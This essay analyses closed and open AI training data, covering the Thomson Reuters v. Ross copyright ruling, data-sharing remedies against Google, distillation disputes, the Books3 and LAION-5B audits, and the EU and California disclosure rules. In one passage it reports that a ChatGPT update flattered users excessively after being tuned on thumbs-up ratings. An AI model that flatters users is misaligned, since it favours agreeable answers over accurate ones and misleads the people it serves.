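LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, because that was easy. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross trained its program on the memos to tell good answers from poor ones.

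These facts come from Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves's (2026) appeals court opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. She also notes that Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search tool, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes. The established company could therefore use the headnotes for the same kind of product that it kept the newcomer from building.

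The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought in 2023 that a jury should decide the case, but in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters on most points. Ross's expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the wording of the opinions. Bibas compared these headnotes with the questions and opinions himself and found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the headnotes. That was about a tenth of the 21,787 in dispute, and he left the others for trial, according to the ABA Journal.

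### What the appeals court decided

Ross argued that copyright didn't protect the headnotes. A headnote has to state the law accurately, so editors usually stay close to the judge's words, which nobody owns. Six legal research platforms supported this argument, as Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) explains. They relied partly on the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect an expression if there is hardly any other way to express the same idea. Without this doctrine, if only a few sentences could state a legal rule correctly, someone who owned the copyright in all of them would nearly own the rule.

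Bibas compared an editor to Michelangelo carving a statue from marble. Two of Ross's supporters, quoted by Project DISCO, replied that a judicial opinion is already "highly sculpted" when the editor gets it. But RELX, which owns Westlaw's rival LexisNexis, told the court that different companies write significantly different headnotes, which, if true, means editors have a choice in how to write them.

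The appeals court sided with Thomson Reuters. It found the small "creative spark" that copyright requires in the choices editors make about which point to summarize, which facts to include and how to make the summary understandable on its own.

The court also rejected Ross's fair use defense. Ross never showed users a headnote, but it used headnotes to build a product with the same purpose and customers as Westlaw. It advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices and persuaded some law firms to switch. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court calling Ross's use of the headnotes "minimally transformative at best".

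Ross's program returned passages from existing opinions and wrote nothing of its own, so it was not generative AI, and the court stressed this. The court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case, but in the transcript that the Third Circuit (2026) filed after the June hearing, Ross's lawyer warns that the earlier ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution".

Both sides in the wider dispute think the decision matters beyond Ross. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's fair use analysis should worry those defendants. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and did fair use a disservice.

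Copyright owners and Authors Alliance disagree about what a judge should compare. The Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in ‘Thomson Reuters v. Ross’ Case Urge Application of Established Standards* describes film studios, record companies and other owners urging the court to look at the ultimate purpose of the copying. On that view, training is only a step towards a product that competes with the original. Authors Alliance (2025) told the court that this confuses competing users with competing uses. It argued that people read headnotes to find the law, whereas Ross extracted statistical patterns from them, and that copyright "does not exist to protect market share". It also pointed out that a parodist may copy a song despite competing with the songwriter for listeners.

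The Copyright Alliance seems to read the court's reasoning correctly but to be too confident about how widely it applies. A chatbot that summarizes the day's news for people who would otherwise read a newspaper looks much like Ross. But one that helps with homework, code and recipes doesn't replace any single original, so a judge could accept the whole Ross decision and still find that training it on novels was fair use.

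### Fair to the publisher, fair to entrants

That court ruled that copying those 2,243 headnotes was unlawful. Whether the result was fair depends partly on whose position one considers.

Thomson Reuters has a good complaint. It paid lawyers to read opinions and write summaries, and Ross used the summaries to avoid doing that work itself, then sold the result to the law firms that Thomson Reuters serves. But the complaint belongs to the company, not to the lawyers who wrote the summaries. They had already received their salaries, and the decision gives them no further payment and no say over who trains on what they wrote.

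The law also protects only part of what was useful to Ross. Editors use as much skill in choosing the right passage as in wording the summary, and the links between headnotes and passages supplied most of the "great" answers. The infringement finding covers headnotes whose wording appeared in the questions. A more careful company might have rewritten every question and still benefited from the editors' judgement, although it could then have faced a claim over the selection of passages.

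It is less clear whether closed datasets give a lasting advantage over new entrants. In *Free Law Project and Legal Tech Innovators File Amicus Brief*, Frank (2025) sees the case as a question of whether new research tools can compete fairly. A newcomer could not buy what it needed at any price, because the seller was also its competitor. But Ross was already paying people to write 25,000 memos, and they could have drafted the questions directly from the opinions, though this would have cost more and taken longer. RELX says its support for Thomson Reuters shows that fair competition in headnotes is possible. But RELX is also a very large publisher, so its example does not show that a startup founded by three recent students could afford to write them.

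A refused licence doesn't by itself put either company in the wrong. Businesses often decline to help competitors, and Authors Alliance argued that someone who asks for permission and doesn't get it may still have a right to fair use. Otherwise it would be safer never to ask. Going through LegalEase is harder to excuse if Ross knew that Thomson Reuters had refused the licence to keep Ross from using its material.

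Ross stopped operating in January 2021, before the decision and less than a year after Thomson Reuters sued. It said the lawsuit had made it impossible to raise more money. For a small company, years of not knowing whether it may use its data can be as damaging as losing the case.

Other start-ups did better. Casetext built a legal assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Thomson Reuters bought the company in 2023 for $650 million. Harvey, which also uses general language models, made a deal in 2025 to draw on LexisNexis's material. So a company could enter the market without owning a library of headnotes, but Harvey, one of the most successful entrants, still wanted access to one.

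### User feedback and exclusive licences

Legal research is a small market. In the wider AI industry, a closed dataset gives a lasting advantage if rivals can't buy it, build something similar or work around it while it still matters.

User feedback is the closed data most likely to give a lasting advantage. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for a function, gets one that fails, and explains what went wrong. The company now has an example of a mistake and its correction. Training on many such examples improves the product, which attracts more programmers, who generate more examples. A competitor with few users can't start this loop by copying the web, because the examples aren't there.

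Cursor, a program for writing code, gives some idea of how much a product can improve by learning from its users. Its developer reported in September 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on which suggestions people accepted and rejected. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. But the developer is a start-up founded in 2022, which shows that a newcomer can start this kind of feedback loop if it finds something that established companies do badly.

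More user feedback doesn't always improve a model, either, because a company still has to work out what the feedback means. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it flatter people excessively. The company later said it had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers over good ones.

Licences are less likely to give a lasting advantage because, as noted earlier, few are formally exclusive. A high price can still shut out competitors. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon reportedly agreed to pay the *New York Times* at least $20 million a year. A small developer can't pay that much, even if the newspaper would gladly sell to it. But these contracts run for only a few years, and a company that wants next year's news has to keep paying. Its advantage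 comes from having more money and lasts only as long as it can outbid others.

### Making Google share its search data

The strongest evidence of a data advantage comes from a US court case about web search. In his August 2024 ruling against Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta described how Google uses data on what people search for and click on to improve its results. He found that Google collects as much of this data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in more than 17 years. The difference matters most for unusual searches, because a search engine with no record of a query can't use earlier users' clicks to work out which results are useful.

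In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of this data. Google must give qualified competitors a limited portion of its web index and some records of how users interact with results, with privacy protections. It doesn't have to share its advertising data. Mehta also barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, browser or Gemini chatbot, but refused to make it sell the browser.

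AI companies may qualify for the data too. Mehta thought they were better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades, and gave this as a reason for caution about stronger remedies. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to withhold the data in the meantime. The government appealed a few weeks later. The order is therefore evidence of what a judge thinks rivals need, but it isn't yet known what they could do with the data.

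The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes a similar requirement without a lawsuit. Google must offer competing search engines anonymized data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, on fair terms. In January 2026 the European Commission began working out the details of how Google should do this, including whether chatbot companies are eligible to receive the data.

Removing names from shared search data often fails to protect people. In 2006, AOL published users' searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from what she had looked up. Stronger anonymization makes the data safer, but it also removes many of the rare queries that competitors lack. A data-sharing remedy could therefore provide mostly common searches that Bing has already seen.

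### The case that rivals catch up

In April 2026 Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry*, argued that worries about data monopolies in generative AI are overstated. They work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. They point out that developers can scrape the web, use open datasets, buy data from brokers, or generate it. Selling a dataset to one company doesn't use it up, so owners have a reason to sell to small developers as well as large ones.

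They also think that good software beats a large collection of user data, and recent history gives this some support. OpenAI got ahead of Google and Meta without a search engine or a social network. By November 2024, seventeen laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4, which had led the field a year earlier. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 61.3 percent of the chatbot market and Google's Gemini had 14.6 percent, despite Google's data from search and YouTube.

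These market shares are good evidence against the claim that old data from other products guarantees success. They are much weaker evidence about new data. ChatGPT's lead gives OpenAI more chatbot conversations than anyone else. If feedback from those conversations improves the product, the market shares are a reason to worry about OpenAI, even though they seem reassuring about Google. Market share also reflects habit, price and reputation, so we can't use it to measure how much any of the data contributed.

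Abbott and Marar's argument about selling to everyone applies to owners who only sell data, but not to Thomson Reuters, which would have lost more from a successful Ross than it could have earned from a licence. Their point that developers increasingly need the right data rather than the most data can also favour owners of closed datasets. A company that needs expert links between legal questions and answers has fewer sources than one that needs any ten million documents, and a competitor may own the best set.

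Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a barrier to entry. Abbott and Marar would call an entry cost a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under the policy meant to remove it. By that definition, a dataset could keep every newcomer out for ten years and still not be a barrier, if forcing the owner to share it would harm consumers more. That may be a sensible test for a regulator, but it doesn't show whether the advantage lasts.

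Abbott and Marar are more persuasive about remedies, since a duty to share data weakens the incentive to produce it. They prefer to rely on existing antitrust law, which lets courts act against a company that abuses its control of data. The Google case shows that this approach can work but is slow, since the government sued in 2020 and both sides were appealing the remedy in 2026.

The other reason to expect rivals to catch up is that user logs have substitutes. A developer without logs can pay people to hold realistic conversations with its model, use another model to simulate the user, or set practice tasks that software can grade. These methods work best for tasks with clear right answers, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to replace records of what millions of people wanted when they asked for help with tasks that have no single right answer, such as writing a resignation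 letter.

### What open models can tell us

Open-weight models have stayed close behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. If closed data gave a large and lasting advantage, we might expect a much wider gap.

But open-weight developers may hold closed data too. Alibaba runs shopping and cloud services, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and both have released open-weight models without their full training data. Their success shows that a company can give away a model and remain competitive, not that it could have built the model without closed data. The gap also comes mostly from tests in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where substitutes for closed data are easiest to make. To learn anything about data, we have to look at who holds what:

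| Kind of model | Example | What the developer publishes | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Claude | Neither weights nor data | Nothing about closed data, since the developer may hold a lot of it |
| Open-weight | Qwen3 | Weights | That a developer needn't keep its weights secret |
| Fully open | Olmo 3 | Weights and data | That public data can produce a model this good, if no closed data reached it indirectly |

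Only the fully open models come close to testing whether closed datasets give a lasting advantage. When the Allen Institute released Olmo 3 in November 2025, it reported that its 32-billion-parameter model nearly matched Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as much text. K2-V2, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed a slightly larger Qwen model from the previous generation and approached a much larger recent one. Apertus, the Swiss model, competed well with open-weight models in a range of languages.

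These results are strong evidence that developers can train a capable model without private data, but they don't show that closed data is useless for training the most capable models. The developers of fully open models have much less money and computing power than the leading laboratories, so their models would probably be worse even with the same data. The Common Pile's models have a further disadvantage unrelated to secrecy because they were trained only on permitted text.

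Olmo 3 is also an imperfect test of whether closed data is needed. Its developers used other companies' models, including versions of Qwen, to produce some of the examples for its later training. Those examples are open for anyone to download, but Qwen learned to write them partly from data that Alibaba has never published. Olmo 3 may therefore have benefited indirectly from a closed dataset.

A clean test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a company's user logs and one without, and compare them on work that users care about. The large companies could do this easily, but they have little reason to publish the results.

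### Whether paying for data protects rich companies

Many developers share the U.S. Department of Justice's view that a duty to license would leave training to the richest companies. Ross cited a Justice Department statement in its appeal, but Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support Ross's fair use defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports.

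A fixed price per work is harder on a small company than on Google, which is one reason people worry about closed datasets. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 for three years' use of a book, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, licensing the roughly 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $2.4 billion. Buying used copies at $5 each would cost about $2.4 million, plus scanning. Abbott and Marar report that the French developer Mistral had raised $553 million by March 2024, less than a quarter of what the licences would have cost. This comparison is rough, since a bulk buyer would pay less per book and no developer needs all of those books.

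Rights-holders reply that the market already works. In the Ross appeal, the News/Media Alliance cited more than 100 licensing agreements with AI companies, and the Association of American Publishers valued the market for training licences at $6 billion, growing to $52.4 billion by 2035. These figures, which the Copyright Alliance summarizes, come from groups that want courts to count lost licence fees. They show that owners are willing to sell. But the named buyers include OpenAI, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and buyers would have to pay the projected $52.4 billion.

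Free copying, like licensing, favours rich companies. If everyone may train on every book, books give nobody an advantage, and the companies with the most computers and private data will win. A rule that saved Mistral the cost of books would save Google the same cost, and Google would still have its search records. Abolishing the need for licences would therefore remove one obstacle for small developers but would not make them equal to large ones.

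How developers pay for training data affects the leading companies' advantage more than whether they pay at all. Under a royalty set at a percentage of revenue, a company with no customers would pay nothing. A collective licence, in which one organization represents many authors, would spare a small developer thousands of negotiations that only a large legal department could manage. Either would entrench the leading companies much less than a price of $5,000 per book.

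"Mandatory licensing" can also mean either that developers must buy a licence, which the owner may refuse to sell, or that owners must sell one at a set price. Ross would have failed under a duty to buy, because Thomson Reuters wouldn't sell, but a duty to sell might have saved it. Authors who want to refuse AI training need the same right that Thomson Reuters used to refuse Ross, so a rule that protects their choice also protects a dominant publisher's. Lawmakers could treat authors and dominant publishers differently, for instance by requiring sales only from companies that control an essential dataset and train on it themselves.

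The leading laboratories also benefit from timing, because they trained their early models before they paid for most of the text. If courts now require licences, newcomers will have to pay for what the leaders got for free, and the leaders will keep the skills, users and model-written data they gained as a result. The Anthropic settlement recovered some money for pirated books but did not affect the trained models. A payment that also covered past training would be fairer to newcomers, though it would be difficult to calculate.

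### How distillation leaks the advantage

A competitor may not need a closed dataset if it can use a model trained on that dataset. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer writes many prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student isn't trained directly on the teacher's user logs or licensed archives, but it can acquire some of the skills the teacher got from them.

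Training a model on another model's outputs can be very cheap. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to make Alpaca by training a small Llama model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Alpaca followed instructions surprisingly well. But researchers at Berkeley soon found that models trained this way copied the original model's confident style more than its knowledge. People rated their answers highly, but tests showed little improvement on tasks that the copied examples didn't cover.

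Distillation has since become more powerful, especially for reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a smaller model on worked solutions from its own R1 model, and the smaller model scored 72.6 percent on a difficult mathematics competition. The same small model scored only 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error on practice problems. So a model can gain more from a stronger model's solutions than from trial and error, at least at that size.

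Distillation doesn't completely remove the advantage. The student model learns only about what its developer thought to ask, and it falls behind again when the teacher model improves. Laboratories can also hide the teacher's reasoning, limit how many questions a customer may ask, and close suspicious accounts. But if some open-weight developers keep up by distilling closed models, the gap between open-weight and closed models may be small because the value of closed data is hard to protect, not because the data is unimportant.

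### The charge of double standards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. Many people resent this because the companies trained on other people's books and websites without asking, and tell novelists who object that learning from published work is fair use.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee. Critics, including Elon Musk, responded that Anthropic had itself taken training data on a huge scale and paid a large settlement over it.

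The laboratories have several replies. They don't object to distillation itself, which they use to make smaller versions of their own models. Their customers agree to terms when they open an account, whereas someone who reads a public web page has usually agreed to nothing. The accused companies allegedly used false identities to evade limits on access. A distilled model may also acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, which Anthropic treats as a security risk. And a competing model replaces the original in the market, while a language model doesn't replace most of the books it learned from.

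The reply about deception is strong, because lying to get an account is wrong even if the company has behaved badly. The reply about contracts is weaker than it looks. Many websites have terms that forbid automated copying, and Google forbids others to train on YouTube's videos. A laboratory that thinks terms of service deserve respect should respect those too, at least when it knows about them. In the United States, nobody holds copyright in text written entirely by a model, so a laboratory usually has to rely on contract where a novelist has copyright. It would be odd to give the laboratory's weaker legal claim more moral weight than the novelist's.

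The reply about competition is the most interesting because the Ross decision supports it. A company that copies a rival's material to build a substitute for the rival's product has a poor claim to fairness, and a company that distills Claude to sell another chatbot does this. But a laboratory that relies on this principle must also accept it when the laboratory does the copying. If its chatbot answers questions that people used to take to a newspaper or a programming forum, the newspaper and the forum can make the same complaint.

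Thomson Reuters's position was more consistent than the laboratories'. It trained its search tool on summaries that its own editors had written, and then refused to let a competitor train on them. The laboratories want the right to refuse distillation of their models, although they trained those models on much material they had no permission to use. They may still have a valid complaint about distillation, but they can't defend both practices by appealing to the freedom to learn.

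A developer could be consistent by allowing others to train on its outputs, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 does. It could also get permission for its own training data and ask others to do the same. Or it could hold that copying is wrong only when it produces a substitute, and accept that it would lose some of its own lawsuits. Outsiders can't easily check which of these a company practises. Anthropic could count suspicious accounts because it ran the service. Someone who has only the finished student model may notice that it writes like Claude, but the web now contains so much of Claude's writing that, without the training data, it is hard to tell whether the model was distilled from Claude or just trained on Claude's text from the web.

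## Whether open data makes developers answerable

If the developer of a suspected copy of Claude published its training data, anyone could search that data for Claude's answers. Finding them would show what the developer had done, but it wouldn't oblige the developer to do anything about it. Holding a developer accountable takes four steps:

1. The developer, or somebody else, discloses something about the data.
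2. An outsider finds a fault in it.
3. Someone responsible for the fault has to answer for it.
4. A consequence follows, such as a correction, a payment or a ban.

Publishing a dataset completes the first step and makes the second easier. The last two steps depend on someone with power over the developer, usually a court, a regulator or a large customer.

### Books3 and the Pile

Shawn Presser, an independent programmer, released Books3 in 2020 so that people outside the large laboratories could also train on books. OpenAI had listed two book collections among GPT-3's training data, but called them only Books1 and Books2 and never explained what was in them. EleutherAI included Books3 in the Pile at the end of that year, and stated in its paper on the Pile that the books came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site.

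Books3 was public, but most of the authors whose books it contained heard nothing about it for more than two years. It was a huge folder of plain text with no usable list of authors, and few novelists read papers about language models. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner wrote programs to extract the ISBNs, the numbers that identify editions of books, and used them to identify about 183,000 titles. The Atlantic then published a search page where authors could look up their names. Reisner could do this only because the dataset was public, but identifying the books also required skill and a reason to look.

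A Danish anti-piracy group soon got the site that hosted Books3 to take it down. Meta had named Books3 in its paper on the first Llama model, and the writers who sued the company in July 2023 relied on that paper. Nvidia, Databricks and Apple later faced similar suits over models whose published descriptions pointed to the same books.

The consequences have been weaker. Meta won on the training claim, and the models trained on Books3 stayed in use. Anthropic's settlement covers books from larger pirate libraries, not Books3. But the open dataset gave the writers in that case enough to start a lawsuit. They first sued over Anthropic's use of the Pile, and learned about the pirate libraries from evidence the company had to hand over.

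### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion web links with captions, and anyone training on it must download the pictures from those links. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and two colleagues examined a smaller predecessor and found pornography, images of rape and racist captions. LAION released LAION-5B the following year, with an automatic score for how likely each picture was to be unsafe.

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse images. Possessing such images is a crime, so he had to find them without looking at them. He used LAION's safety scores to pick out the links most likely to lead to explicit material and submitted them to PhotoDNA, a service that compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with those of known abuse images. The fingerprint barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses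 a picture. PhotoDNA can match only images that investigators have already catalogued, so Thiel also searched for pictures that closely resembled the matches and ran a classifier designed to detect new abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully handle such images, checked the results.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. About one link in 1.8 million was suspect, so a developer checking a random sample by eye would almost certainly have missed these entries. The true number was probably higher, since many links had stopped working and no detection method catches everything.

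LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, having removed 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford and two child protection organizations. These included the 1,008 links that experts had confirmed.

Human Rights Watch found a different problem while the dataset was offline. It reviewed fewer than one in a million of the entries but found 170 ordinary photographs of Brazilian children, some with names or locations that made the children easy to identify. Families had posted many of the photographs on blogs or in videos that few people watched. A parent may own the copyright in such a picture, but the complaint is about the child's privacy, which a legal test limited to copyright would not cover.

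All four steps worked for LAION itself. Researchers found the faults, and LAION removed the links. The steps worked less well for the companies that had used the dataset. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on part of LAION-5B, and Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on it. The company Runway removed its official copy of the model in August 2024, but thousands of people had already downloaded it.

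Closed datasets can contain the same material. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in data it had collected for training. Amazon said it removed them before training, which is better than what happened with LAION-5B. But it didn't disclose the images' sources, and the US clearing house for such reports said it couldn't act on those from Amazon. If the dataset had been open, its links would have shown where the images came from.

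If a developer doesn't check its training data or doesn't report what it finds, outsiders can only suspect a problem. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a suit filed in California in 2026 alleging that Elon Musk's company xAI trains its chatbot Grok on abusive images that Grok itself generated. Nobody outside the company can repeat Thiel's procedure on xAI's data to find out whether the allegation is true.

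### Tracing an output to its source

Open data also lets people trace parts of a model's answer back to its training data. In 2025 the Allen Institute released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds long, unusual runs of words that appear both in an answer from one of its Olmo models and in the trillions of tokens the model learned from. It highlights them in the answer and shows the user the training documents that contain them, usually within seconds. If Olmo gives the wrong date for a battle, a user may find a web page with the same mistake in the same words.

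A match doesn't prove the page caused the answer. Thousands of other pages may make the same claim in different words, and the tool finds only exact matches. The tool is better at showing that a model reproduced a poem than at showing whose paintings or essays influenced its style, so it can't be used to calculate what a developer owes each creator.

The same kind of search can show whether the training data included questions from a published test. Companies don't usually reveal this themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

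Tracing tools help only with the second step. The Allen Institute publishes its data by choice, and a user who finds a false or stolen passage can complain but can't make the institute retrain the model. Open developers often do respond, partly because people who publish their data tend to care about such complaints. This makes the evidence hard to interpret, because the developers who are easiest to examine may also be the ones who least need outside scrutiny.

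### The penalty on openness

Openness also makes a dataset an easy target. Langlais and colleagues list several datasets and models that their makers or hosts suddenly withdrew. Besides Books3 and LAION-5B, the list includes GEITje, a Dutch language model whose developer took it down after complaints about its training data, and MATH, a widely used set of mathematics problems that disappeared after a copyright notice. Each removal stopped other researchers from repeating experiments that had used the material. The developers, often individuals or small research groups, lost what they had invested.

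A company that keeps its training data secret is harder to sue. In the United States, a plaintiff usually has to state enough facts to make a claim plausible before a judge will let her demand the company's files. An author whose book is on a published list of training data has those facts. An author who only suspects a company can try to get its model to reproduce her book, but this may yield little. The experts in *Kadrey* could not get more than 50 words out of Llama. Without a leak or somebody else's lawsuit, she may never find out whether the company used her book.

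Meta's behaviour is consistent with this incentive. Its paper on the first Llama model listed the sources of the training data, including Books3. The paper on Llama 2, which appeared less than two weeks after the book authors sued, said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Meta said it withheld the details for competitive reasons. The plaintiffs later alleged that it wanted to avoid scrutiny by people whose work it had copied. Both explanations could be true, and the Llama 2 paper was probably mostly written before the suit, but anyone comparing the two papers could see that the less detailed one was safer to publish.

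Secrecy doesn't always prevent lawsuits, however. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have accused the companies behind Grok of training on pirated books. A company that hides its copying may also pay more if the copying is exposed in court. US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, and in many courts the three-year deadline for suing starts only when the owner discovers the copying or should have discovered it. Anthropic kept its pirated library secret, and it paid far more than any open project could have.

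Secrecy makes a lawsuit less likely and delays any that comes, but it can make losing more expensive. That suits a company that expects to be rich in five years, because it can train now and pay any damages later from the model's revenue. A volunteer who publishes a dataset gets the complaint immediately and has no revenue to pay damages from.

Authors can still reasonably object to open datasets. The people whose books were in Books3 had a legitimate grievance, and a pirate collection doesn't become acceptable because its maker was candid about it. Pressure from authors also did some good, because EleutherAI helped build the Common Pile, a successor to the Pile made of permitted text. But that pressure hardly reached companies that had never said what they trained on.

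A better response would make secrecy less advantageous. Some European lawmakers have proposed that courts presume a developer used a work if there are signs that it did, unless the developer can prove otherwise. A company with good records could easily answer a false accusation, but one that had hidden or lost its records would probably lose. Lawmakers could also give non-commercial projects a fixed period to remove a fault before anyone could claim damages, which is roughly what LAION did on its own initiative. The most direct option, which the EU and California have both tried, is to make every developer disclose something, so that no developer is singled out for being honest.

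### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office, which regulates these models for the Commission, issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* says developers must post the completed summary on their website, and wherever else they distribute the model, by the time the model goes on the EU market. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027.

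The template requires developers to name the large public datasets they used. For data from their own crawlers, they must list the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content they took, though smaller companies may list fewer. They must also report whether they used customers' data or text from other models, and how they handled opt-outs and illegal content. For licensed data, they can confirm that they have licences without naming the publishers.

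Other answers are very broad. For text, a developer chooses one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one dataset in it could be nearly ten thousand times as large as another. The owner of a large news website has a fair chance of finding the site's domain on the list, but a novelist whose book the developer bought and scanned will find at most a general description of such sources.

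In the EU's first generative AI case, Szpunar saw no sign that Google had trained on the Hungarian publisher's articles. Even an official summary that listed only domains could have helped the publisher. If its domain had been listed, it would have had some evidence that Google had trained on its articles, though not of which ones.

A regulator can enforce the summary requirement. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order corrections. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests three weeks after these powers took effect. The Office has also opened channels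 for complaints and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may matter most for training data, because an employee can know about a pirated library that no summary mentions.

Under the Act's preamble, however, the Office should check whether developers have met their duties without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance. A developer could therefore satisfy this rule by publishing a complete and accurate summary of unlawful copying. The copyright owners would still have to sue. The summary would give them a lead, much as the Pile's paper did, but not the files that let Reisner find the titles.

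### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect in January 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics. The law applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and military systems.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* runs to fewer than 300 words and covers all the company's systems together. Its statement on copyright is that OpenAI uses "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain". Suppose that an illustrator reads it to find out whether OpenAI trained on her drawing of a fox:

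| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data | Which websites or partners |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video | How many pictures |
| Bought or licensed | Some data comes through partnerships | Whether anyone was paid for her work |
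| Personal information | The datasets may include some, despite steps to reduce it | Whether any of it is hers |
| Dates | Collection began in about 2018 and continues, and OpenAI first used the data in 2021 | Which systems learned from which data |

The last row is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so the company must have used some training data before 2021. The statement may refer only to the systems that the law covers, but it includes no such explanation, and readers can't check.

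PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and well short of detailing particular datasets. Other companies will probably imitate this level of detail. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) says many developers seem to have been waiting to see what the leading laboratories would post.

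xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025, arguing that the state's law on disclosing AI training data is unconstitutional because it forces the company to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company said the law gives competitors "a roadmap" to how xAI builds its models.

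Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had described its secrets too generally for him to tell them apart from common knowledge in the field. On free speech, he treated the required summaries as commercial information that helps people choose a product, but this was a closer question. In extracts quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing" and that evidence might yet show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

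The judge imagined a consumer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data, so that she can decide whether to rely on it. OpenAI's statement wouldn't tell her, because it mentions medical research only as something the company's systems can help with.

xAI appealed. The state's reply, summarized in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), was that the law requires factual information about a product, which is "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, supported the state. Its page on *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure laws can weaken that control. The appeals court heard the case on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their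 training data?*, found no decision ten days later, and the duty to publish remains in force meanwhile.

To answer the trade secret argument, California's lawyers stress that the law requires only general descriptions, but the more general the descriptions are, the harder it is to show that they help anyone. A list of websites would help the illustrator much more, but it would also strengthen xAI's argument that it was losing something valuable. This conflict is real for a company that has found an unusual source of good data, but much less serious for data that every large developer already uses, such as Common Crawl.

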